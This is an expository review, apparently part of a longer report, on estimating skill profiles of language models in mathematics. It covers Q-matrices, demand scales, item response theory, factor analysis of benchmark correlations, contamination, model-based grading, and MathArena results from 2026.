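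The method replaced the label for complex numbers with labels for solving equations and finding the range of functions. Liu and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But a solver who considered only real roots would miss the value 2, so the problem requires some knowledge of complex numbers. Labels that fit the answers better can match the meaning of the skill's name less closely, which makes a profile built on them harder to interpret.

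In simulations with known skills, the method usually recovered them. In a difficult case with 30 skills and 1,000 items, it got about 98% of individual skills right but only 51–61% of complete profiles. A theorem guarantees good results as the data grow, but it assumes that every possible combination of skills occurs among the models. With 28 skills there are more than 268 million combinations, and the study had only 2,765 models, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the study.

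### Demand scales from 0 to 5

A Q-matrix records whether a problem requires a skill but not how much of it. An easy sum and a very hard integral would both get a 1 for calculating.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the zeros and ones with 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. Each level has a written description and three example questions. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing a collection called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

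A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and attribute it to the second skill, the only one below the level demanded. To measure ability on one scale, they use only items whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They then plot the success rate at each level and fit a curve. This gave Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences.

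These abilities don't depend on which other models took the test, whereas in ordinary item response theory a new group of models can change every estimate. Adding harder items need not change these abilities either. But the selection rule allows items that demand another skill at the same level. If the items that demand level 4 in abstraction also demand level 4 in logic, a low success rate could be due to a weakness in either skill.

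The scales are also rather broad for this report's purposes. One scale covers building new concepts, relating one domain to another and generalising from examples, so a low score on it could reflect weak learning, transfer or abstraction. GAUSS places these in separate sub-skills.

### Estimating 35 abilities for 41 models

*Beyond Scores* goes from items to profiles in four steps. First, the 41 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, answered all 2,599 items from the three benchmarks, and each answer counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

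The second step is to label the items with a Q-matrix. Twenty-two of the matrix's 35 abilities are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or graph theory, so much of the profile is a breakdown by topic. The other 13 are kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing errors.

The third step is a response model that adapts multidimensional item response theory. It represents each language model by 35 abilities between 0 and 1. Each item has a difficulty for every ability and a single discrimination. For each required ability, the response model calculates

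(ability − difficulty) × discrimination,

and it uses 0 for all the others. If a model has ability 0.8 in algebra and an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1, the result is 0.3. A small neural network turns the 35 results into a chance of success. Its weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance. Training adjusts the abilities, the item values and the network until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

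The last step tests the profiles on new items. *Beyond Scores* repeatedly set aside 10% of a benchmark's items, estimated the abilities from the rest, and predicted the held-out answers. It measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that an item the model got right had a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The average AUC for each model was between 0.80 and 0.89. When the abilities were estimated from one benchmark and the new items came from another, it was between 0.77 and 0.86.

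These figures are higher than the 0.5 that *Beyond Scores* reports for two simpler methods, which use overall accuracy and a single ability, but the design of the comparison guaranteed that 0.5. All the new items received the same difficulty and discrimination, so a method with one ability had to predict the same chance of success for every item and couldn't rank them.

A fairer comparison would use the same average profile for all 41 models. If integrals are hard for every model, this profile would also rank integrals below simple sums, without any information about individual strengths. *SkillEval* runs a test of this kind on its own items, with difficulties estimated from the items' text. The average AUC was 0.68 when 200 new models shared one profile, and only 0.69 when each model had its own profile, estimated from 7,618 of its answers.

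The estimates are also unstable for abilities with few items. *Beyond Scores* found that weak correlations between estimated ability and accuracy occurred where an ability had fewer than ten items. Two abilities, constructing procedures and carrying them out, have no items in any of the three benchmarks. The response model still gives every language model a score for them, but no answer can affect these scores, so they stay at their initial values from the start of training. A published profile should leave them blank. *SkillEval* has more data, with an average of 139 items per skill, but 36 of its 100 skills have fewer than ten.

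### Validity checked on the same answers

*Beyond Scores* claims strong criterion validity, meaning that its estimates agree with an outside measure. For each of 35 abilities, it ranked the models by their estimated ability and by their accuracy on the items that require that ability. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.7 on at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 abilities, and on all three for nine.

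But the accuracy isn't independent of the ability estimates, because both come from the same answers. If a model gets 45 of 50 geometry items right, the response model will tend to give it a high geometry ability, and comparing that ability with 90% accuracy on those 50 items mainly shows that the response model fit the answers. The fit also has plenty of freedom, because the network has about 400,000 weights and MATH-500 provides only 20,500 answers from the 41 models.

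Comparing estimates between benchmarks gives better evidence because the items differ. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in each benchmark, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. But strong models do well at nearly everything, so part of this agreement would appear however the items were labelled.

*SkillEval* measured how much the labels contribute. It estimated skills for 3,811 models, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out items. The table shows the correlation that remained after *SkillEval* removed the effect of other scores the models already had, for the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items. For the last column, it shuffled the skill labels of the held-out items within each benchmark.

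| Scores accounted for | Correlation with real labels | Correlation with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

For these data, scores based on the new skill labels therefore add some information beyond overall and benchmark accuracy, but very little beyond ordinary scores for the existing subtasks.

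*SkillEval* profiles are at least repeatable. When the researchers retrained the system from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96. The fixed Q-matrix makes this possible, but it also means a wrong label causes the same error every time.

One practical test of the profiles is to use them to choose the best model for each question. Over all held-out questions, this gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the model that had been most accurate in training. Separate skills helped much less in mathematics. On 264 MATH problems, choosing by skill profile gave 54.2% correct answers, compared with 53.0% for always using the model with the highest single ability score, a difference of about three problems.

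Profiles can also save testing time. After each answer, *SkillEval* can choose the next item from those whose result is most uncertain, favouring items that test several skills. With 20 items chosen this way, it predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as with 100 random ones.

### Finding the missing skill by supplying steps

All these methods infer the missing skill from patterns across many answers. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) looks for it within a single problem, by giving the model the results of successive steps until it succeeds. Supplying a step's result changes the problem's Q-matrix entry for that step's skill from 1 to 0, if no later step needs the same skill.

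In an example from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. The steps are 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Suppose a model fails the problem and still fails when told that Janet uses seven eggs, but succeeds when also told that nine are left. It can do the multiplication, so it struggles either with the subtraction or with doing the subtraction and multiplication together. Asking for the subtraction separately would help distinguish the two.

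The result doesn't show whether the model can add, because the model never had to add in the version it solved. The problem can also be solved without addition, by subtracting three and then four. An and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several valid ways to divide a problem into steps. When they had two language models divide the problems, the lists of the five most common sticking points shared 3.7 entries on average.

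They tested six small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on GSM8K, hard problems from MATH and questions about dates and times. On the hard MATH problems, the most common difficulty was translating the problem into algebra, which accounted for 41–63 problems per model.

The method probably overestimates this number. It always starts by supplying the first step, and translation into algebra often comes early. If a model succeeds only because the new wording gives it another chance, the method attributes the original failure to the first step. A control by An and colleagues suggests that this happens. When they took problems that models had solved with help and replaced the supplied results with meaningless text, the models still solved about 12% of them.

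Even so, the method can distinguish between models with similar overall scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B got 31.8% and 32.5% of the date and time questions right. On 65 questions about finding free slots in overlapping schedules, Qwen failed 15 even when it had every step but the last, while Granite failed five.

STaD needs steps whose results a grader can check, so it suits calculations better than proofs. For some proofs, an evaluator could supply intermediate facts instead. For example, if a model must prove that the law (x*x)*y = y*x makes an operation commutative, the evaluator could first give it the fact that s*s = s for every square s, and then the fact that squares commute with every element. A model that succeeds only after the second fact can finish the proof but probably had trouble finding or proving that fact.

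## Whether the skills are separate abilities

Every method of estimating a skill profile starts from a list of skills and produces a score for each, even if several names on the list refer to the same ability. Whether abstraction, transfer and learning from reading are separate abilities is a question of discriminant validity, which researchers usually study by comparing many models.

### How factor analysis works

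Factor analysis is a way to explain the correlations among many tests with a few hidden quantities, called factors. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation. The table shows two invented sets of results for a large group of models taking four tests.

| Pair of tests | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and transfer | 0.72 | 0.72 |
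| Abstraction and reading | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Abstraction and calculating | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Transfer and reading | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Transfer and calculating | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Reading and calculating | 0.42 | 0.72 |

With a single factor, we assume that a model's score on each test is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

Each test has a fixed loading, which measures how strongly its score depends on the factor. The remainder covers everything specific to the test, including luck. If we rescale the scores and the factor to have the same spread, and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

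In case 1, one factor with loadings of 0.9 for abstraction, 0.8 for transfer, 0.7 for reading and 0.6 for calculating reproduces all six correlations. For example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No single factor can reproduce the correlations in case 2. With one factor, the first and last correlations in the column would multiply to the product of all four loadings, and so would the second and fifth. Both products are 0.30 in case 1, but they are 0.52 and 0.04 in case 2. Case 2 therefore needs at least two factors, one mainly for abstraction and transfer and the other mainly for reading and calculating.

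A loading squared is the share of a test's variance (the spread of the models' scores) that the factor explains. In case 1, the factor explains 81% of the variance for abstraction and 36% for calculating, and an average of 57.5% across the four tests. But it explains 100% of the common variance, the part that the tests share. Some studies report the percentage of total variance and others the percentage of common variance, so their figures are not directly comparable.

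A strong factor also does not show how good the models are at each skill. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on calculating and 40%, 30% and 20% on transfer, the correlation is 1, although every model does 50 points worse on transfer. A skill profile could reveal this shared weakness if the items for both skills were comparably hard, but it would distinguish the three models no better than a single score.

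### Evidence for a general factor

The correlations among real benchmarks look much more like case 1. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct.

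Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, got a similar result from a later version of the same public leaderboard, so the two studies are not independent. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (a model at two reasoning settings counts twice) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which covered professional work, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and parallel analysis again kept one factor.

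Epoch AI found that the median correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks was 0.79 when the benchmarks came from the same category and 0.68 when they came from different categories. The categories therefore make some difference, but a model's score in one is a good guide to its score in another.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the ability to predict the next word. Both mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, loaded strongly on reasoning. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12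 tests in 2024 and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

### Evidence for several factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reached a very different count. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, proposed a name for each factor after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings:

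- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and bias
- long-document comprehension
- instruction following and generation
- answering questions in specialist domains
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

None of the eight factors is mathematics. The mathematics task loaded on precision and fidelity, as did a task on summarising stories faithfully. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to both tasks rewarding exactness. If they are right, the mathematics score may reflect careful copying of symbols as much as mathematical reasoning.

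The count of eight depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, together with Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than an average single task. Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are nearly as many tasks as models. In purely random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, about 18 factors would pass it. The method also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so a general ability can't appear as a correlation between them and has to be spread over several. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the only correct number.

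Smaller groups of benchmarks can exist beneath a general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most. This first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Because newer models do better at everything, Krakauer then removed each benchmark's trend over time, which reduced the share to 77%.

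With the trend removed, the two mathematics benchmarks fell into different groups. GSM8K, a set of word problems, correlated with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (0.90), while MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.86). The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA was only 0.47. This is some evidence for sorting problems by the skills they require rather than treating mathematics as one ability, but 19 models are too few to settle the question.

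Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the original scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This subtraction produces negative correlations by itself, although Krakauer interprets them as signs of specialisation hidden by the general factor. The five benchmarks loaded about equally on the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

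In a different test, Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. For the four benchmarks on professional work, the average explained 77% of the variance in new data and the three factors explained 81%. The factors usually improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too. The advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those were less accurate overall. So the scores seem to contain a little information that a single number doesn't capture, even though they passed a standard test for a single factor.

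### Whether the general factor is model size

Larger language models, which have more adjustable weights, do better on most tasks. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for size, because psychologists developed it for people, who have no comparable number. Kearns argues that the general factor found in language models is largely a stand-in for size.

The evidence comes from the scores of 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include tracking shuffled objects, working out an order from clues and detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. A curve based on size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

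Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which has two stages. In the first, each ability depends partly on size:

ability = w × ln(size) + remainder.

In the second, each task score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error specific to the task. If w is 0.5 for some ability, a model with 70 billion parameters should be 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15 units ahead of one with 7 billion on that ability. If it is 1.5 units ahead, the remaining 0.35 must come from something other than size, such as better training data.

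The structured model also stretches the scale of the scores. It replaces each score by

ln((score − guess) / (1 − score)),

where guess is the score that random guessing would give. For questions with two options, a score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 95% becomes 2.20. The last five points therefore count for more than half as much as the fifteen before them, which reflects how hard it is to improve a score that is already high.

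In the structured model, no ability dominated. Of the three largest, one covered simple counting and parsing and accounted for 41% of the common variance. The second, which covered reasoning and tasks that need some intuition about meaning, accounted for 36%, and the third, which covered keeping track of many steps, accounted for 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

That conclusion is too strong. When Kearns stretched the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale, rather than size, broke up the dominant factor. All three abilities also still rise with size, so they are likely to correlate with one another, and a general factor can remain in those correlations. More directly, removing the effect of size from each task's scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains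 part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained.

Zhu repeated this check on the leading commercial models using release date instead of size, which their developers rarely publish. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the first factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for this drop ran from −5 to 33 points. Unlike size, which might be a nuisance variable, release date also reflects better data and training, so removing its effect removes real improvements in ability.

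### Predicting a task the model has not seen

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities carry over to new tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to work out how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The table shows the average squared error of these predictions on the stretched scale.

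| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. This could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 19 tosses 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error came from one task, on sequences of events in time. Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

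The comparison with size is clearer because the structured model predicted results better than size alone on all 19 tasks, with less than a third of the average error. Two language models of the same size can therefore differ in ways that carry over from one task to another, so ability doesn't depend only on size.

### One factor across models, several abilities within a model

A general factor would not show that a model has one general ability, even if the factor were unrelated to model size. Over the past fifteen years, phones have gained both better cameras and longer-lasting batteries, so a factor analysis of phones from that period would produce a strong general factor, even though cameras and batteries are separate components.

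Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Correlations between models can't easily distinguish the two.

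Epoch AI sees a hint in its own data that the skills are separate abilities. The first component explained about half the variance. A second, only borderline significant, separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that leaned most towards computer tasks were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding and similar tasks. If there were only one ability, this effort should have made the models just as strong at mathematics.

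A third possibility, which Krakauer traces to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, is that tests correlate because each draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills and each test depends equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A large set of such tests will show a general factor even though no general ability exists.

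Mathematical test items on transfer and on reading could easily both require the solver to parse notation, rearrange an equation and notice a special case. Both scores would then rise when a model got better at algebra, even if it had not improved at transferring methods or learning from texts.

### What whole-benchmark scores hide

Most of these studies analysed one score per benchmark or task. Such scores are a poor basis for deciding whether abstraction, transfer and reading are separate skills, because a benchmark can mix all three. Even if the three skills were unrelated and varied equally across models, two benchmarks that weighted them slightly differently would produce strongly correlated scores.

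| Benchmark | Abstraction | Transfer | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.33/0.34, or about 0.97. An analyst who saw only the totals would take this as strong evidence for a single ability. Adding more benchmarks with similar mixtures of skills would make the evidence look even stronger.

Factor analysis can separate two skills only if some tests depend more on one and some more on the other. Few existing tests differ in this way for abstraction, transfer and reading. *Beyond Scores* estimates 35 abilities from individual answers, which is better than using total scores, but it assumes its list of abilities is correct and uses very few items to measure abstraction.

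### Should categories come from human learners?

The dispute over the number of factors is connected to a dispute over where the categories should come from. GAUSS and the two lists from psychology base their categories on what people do when they think. Kearns calls this approach "top-down" and considers it misguided for language models, which differ from people in how they learn and in how predictably they improve with size. The alternative is to start with the models' scores and group the tasks whose scores are correlated.

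Some evidence supports this criticism. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac tried to fit abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to their 591 models, but the planned division did not fit acceptably. Reading and writing merged with specialist knowledge, which the theory treats as a separate ability.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can fail the same test for different reasons. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models and compared the results with those of small groups of people. In one test of working memory, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves, and scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures,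 so a low score on the test means something different for a model than for a person.

Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse in the conditions that people found harder. For the other eight, the relation was close to zero or negative. Those two were among the strongest models tested, so models might become more like people as they improve, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

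There is also a good case for human categories, because some demands come from the mathematics and apply to any solver. To prove that every operation satisfying a certain law is commutative, a solver who doesn't already know a proof has to reason from the law, because checking examples can't cover all operations. Human categories also match what users want to know. A mathematician with a new definition wants a model that can work with it, so a score for learning from reading would be useful even if the model used the same mechanism for abstraction.

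An analysis that starts from the scores also depends on human categories. People designed the tests, so a skill such as transfer can't appear in the results if nobody has written items on it. Somebody also has to name the factors. The names that Maimon and colleagues report came from language models, which learned the vocabulary of skills from human writing.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a category can describe either what an item demands or how a model's abilities are organised. Human categories are a reasonable basis for writing and sorting items. They might also describe separate abilities in a model, but that is a hypothesis, and it could be true for one generation of models and false for the next.

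### A study that could decide the question

A convincing study would need many items for each skill, because luck in short tests makes abilities look more separate than they are. Suppose abstraction and transfer are the same ability, and the models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the measured scores would be only about 0.08 with two items per skill, compared with about 0.8 with 96. Researchers can correct for this effect, but the correction is unreliable for very short tests.

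Each skill would also need items that demand little of the other skills, and the topics and answer formats would have to be the same for every skill. Otherwise a shared topic could be mistaken for a shared ability, as might happen with the GAUSS items on random curves.

The study should compare many models of similar size that came out at about the same time. Zhu gives the same advice to anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose between current models. But similar models have similar scores, so the tests must be longer. If the standard deviation of the true scores fell to 5 points, bringing the correlation in the example back to 0.8 would take about 400 items per skill.

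The number of models also affects how precise the estimate is. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.90 with 30 models and from 0.72 to 0.86 with 100. These intervals assume that the models are independent, and 100 retrained copies of three base models would provide much less information than 100 independent models.

The deep and contingent worlds would still be hard to tell apart from correlations alone, so the study should also try to change one skill at a time. Researchers could train three copies of one model, one each on abstraction, transfer and reading, then test every copy on all three skills. Training on any one skill should raise all three scores if there is a single ability, but mainly that skill's score if the abilities are separate. The experiment comparing training by approach with training by topic used a similar design, and rotating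 the training sets as it did would help cancel differences in their quality.

A fourth copy should practise something else, such as calculation, for the same length of time, because training often improves a model's general habits, such as finishing a proof or giving the answer in the right form. The copy trained on abstraction might gain 12 points on abstraction and 5 on transfer. If the copy trained on calculation also gains 5 points on transfer, the first copy's gain on transfer is not evidence that abstraction and transfer are partly the same ability.

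Researchers can afford such experiments mainly on small models, and the results may differ for the largest ones. The training could also be too narrow to improve the intended skill. A model that practises on equational laws might learn a few tricks for those laws and get no better at reasoning from axioms in general. Its transfer score would then stay the same even if abstraction and transfer were one ability. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test abstraction on structures not in the training, such as graphs or vector spaces, and draw conclusions about the other skills only if the abstraction score had gone up.

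## Checking skill scores against memorisation, grading errors and research results

A benchmark can correctly label skills that really are separate and still give misleading scores. The model may have seen the answers in training, the grader may pass wrong answers, or newer models may have overtaken the one in the profile. Fresh items and reliable graders help with these problems. Research results are a further check because they show what models can do outside a test.

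### Problems with public answers

Some GAUSS problems may already be in models' training data. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing sources that training data was unlikely to include, but they count "online forum problems" among these sources. Forums such as MathOverflow are public, and the replies often contain the answer. Besides the faulty proofs, the olympiad problem and the Jane Street puzzle mentioned earlier, the GAUSS items include a 2021 MathOverflow question about how a sequence grows and a problem from a 2024 modelling contest. The GAUSS paper also prints reference solutions next to its problems, so the training data of any model trained since September 2025 may include those too.

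Memorised answers can raise a model's scores on some skills more than on others. Suppose a model can solve half the items for each of two skills, but also remembers the answers to 40% of the items for the second. It will score 50% on the first skill and 40% + 60% × 50% = 70% on the second, although it is equally good at both.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers test for contamination when they build a benchmark, keep some items private and check whether common training datasets include the benchmark's sources. They also warn that training methods gradually come to suit the items in popular benchmarks, even if no model trains on them, because researchers try new methods on these benchmarks and keep the ones that raise the score.

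### Questions from new papers

Designers can also keep replacing the questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, an evaluation project based at ETH Zurich, does this. The project began with new competition problems, and the official juries of two 2025 university competitions graded the models' answers. It has since retired all its competition tests because of saturation and worries about contamination.

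MathArena has three tests based on recent research papers. In ArXivMath, the model has to find a final answer. In BrokenArXiv, it has to try to prove a false claim, for example that in some finite non-commutative group of odd order, two random elements commute with probability 1/17. In ArXivLean, it has to write a proof in Lean. The first two tests get new questions about once a month and the third every quarter.

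For ArXivMath, a language model reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then reads each remaining paper in full and either writes a question that the paper answers or rejects the paper. In a separate step, it checks that the question has a single answer, makes sense without the paper and contains no hints. Finally, a person reviews the question. One edition takes about $100 of model use and a day of human work, and counts towards the rankings for three months. Models can run calculations during the test but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper.

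If memorisation were inflating scores, models would do better on ArXivMath editions published before their release than on later ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the scores were almost always very similar. Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores also correlated at 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions are written by human experts. This correlation is somewhat reassuring about ArXivMath's model-written questions, although strong models would do well on both tests anyway.

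A model can't have memorised the answers to new questions, but it may have memorised the method. This matters most for transfer, where an item is useful only if the method is new to the area. MathArena is also limited to the questions that new papers provide, and it doesn't label them by skills such as abstraction or transfer.

### Grading answers, proofs and ideas

Final answers are the easiest to grade. ArXivMath originally used a program that compared formulas, but it became unreliable as the answers grew more complicated. A language model now compares each answer with the stored one, and it correctly graded 99.65% of responses to earlier editions. However, a model can guess a final answer or find it by a shortcut, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which skill the model used.

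For proofs in Lean, the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. For ArXivLean, a mathematician experienced in Lean compares the two, and a separate tool stops the model from changing the statement. The mathematician also keeps only results that someone could reasonably prove in Lean, which limits the mathematics the test covers.

Proofs in ordinary language need a judge, and *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade proofs of 300 results from theoretical computer science papers. The judge is given the published proof and grades each answer four times. An answer passes if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. On a set of 100 proofs, half of them correct, the judge's decisions matched those of human experts more than 90% of the time. Paparas and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on this same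 task, so its accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

Even a judge that is 90% accurate affects the scores noticeably. If it is wrong about a tenth of correct proofs and a tenth of incorrect ones, a model that proves none of the results will score 10%, one that proves 30% will score 34%, and one that proves 70% will score 66%. The gap between the last two shrinks from 40 points to 32.

BrokenArXiv avoids much of this difficulty because the claim in each problem is false, so the judge only has to recognise what the model did and doesn't have to check a proof. A model gets three points for saying that the claim is false, two for saying that it has no proof of the original claim, one for proving something different without saying so, and none for claiming a proof. The judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

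| What the model produces | How it is graded | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer (ArXivMath) | A model compares it with the stored answer | 99.65% with the correct label |
| Response to a false claim (BrokenArXiv) | A model classifies the response | 95% with a person |
| Written proof (TCS-Bench) | A model compares it with the published proof | Over 90% with experts |
| Formal proof (ArXivLean) | Lean checks each step | Not needed once the statement is right |

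None of these methods works for the most open-ended skills. In GAUSS, a model that poses a new problem gets two points if the problem is "novel" and one if it is "somewhat novel". There is no stored answer to compare it with and nothing for Lean to check. The same is true of explaining an idea to a beginner or judging which proof is more elegant. Transfer also depends partly on judgement, because the grader has to decide which area a method comes from. A person or model therefore has to grade these skills with a rubric, which is the least reliable method. GAUSS gives each answer a single score and does not measure agreement between graders.

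Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are hard to grade, and plan to compare model graders with human ones. They would need to correct for chance agreement, because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will still agree 82% of the time. The comparison should also cover each skill separately, because a lenient grader can make a model look better at a skill than it is. If a grader accepts every good answer and a fifth of the bad ones, a score of 50% becomes 60%. As earlier sections showed, GAUSS graders gave full marks to faulty answers on abstraction, transfer and reading.

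### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Similar weaknesses are common in language-model benchmarks of all kinds. To find them, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down with a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, and 29 experts then selected and assessed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

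- Only 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- In 61.2% of cases the definition combined several abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret.
- About 39% chose at least some of their items because they were easy to obtain.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. Two reviewers assessed each paper in a sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, but errors of this size wouldn't explain why only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

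Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from the intended ability or from something else.
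8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

A skill taxonomy is one way to follow the first recommendation, and GAUSS defines all its sub-skills. But a taxonomy also makes the second and sixth recommendations harder to follow, because every extra skill needs its own controls and enough items for a useful confidence interval.

### How quickly a profile goes out of date

The table shows MathArena's results for five models in autumn 2026. The last column estimates each model's average over all current questions.

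| Model | Final answers, October | False claims, October | Lean proofs, September | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% | 62.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% | – | 40.5% |

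On the same overall scale, GPT-5 scores a little under 20% and o4-mini 17.6%. MathArena estimates such scores with item response theory when a model hasn't attempted all the current questions. GAUSS compared versions of these two models, so its published profile describes a level of ability that the best models far exceeded within about a year.

Progress has been uneven across skills, so adding the same number of points to each would not bring the old profile up to date. The best models get close to full marks on final answers but prove fewer than half of the Lean theorems. Gemini 4 Argon does well on final answers, but on false claims it scores below the 66.7% that a model would get by admitting failure every time. Claude leads GPT-6.1 Sol by six problems on the Lean test, which has only 53.

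Tests also become too easy as models improve. BrokenArXiv was MathArena's hardest test when it appeared in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra has since saturated that version. Even on the harder August version, the model didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It answered that the claim was false in 77 of them and that it could not find a proof in the other 91.

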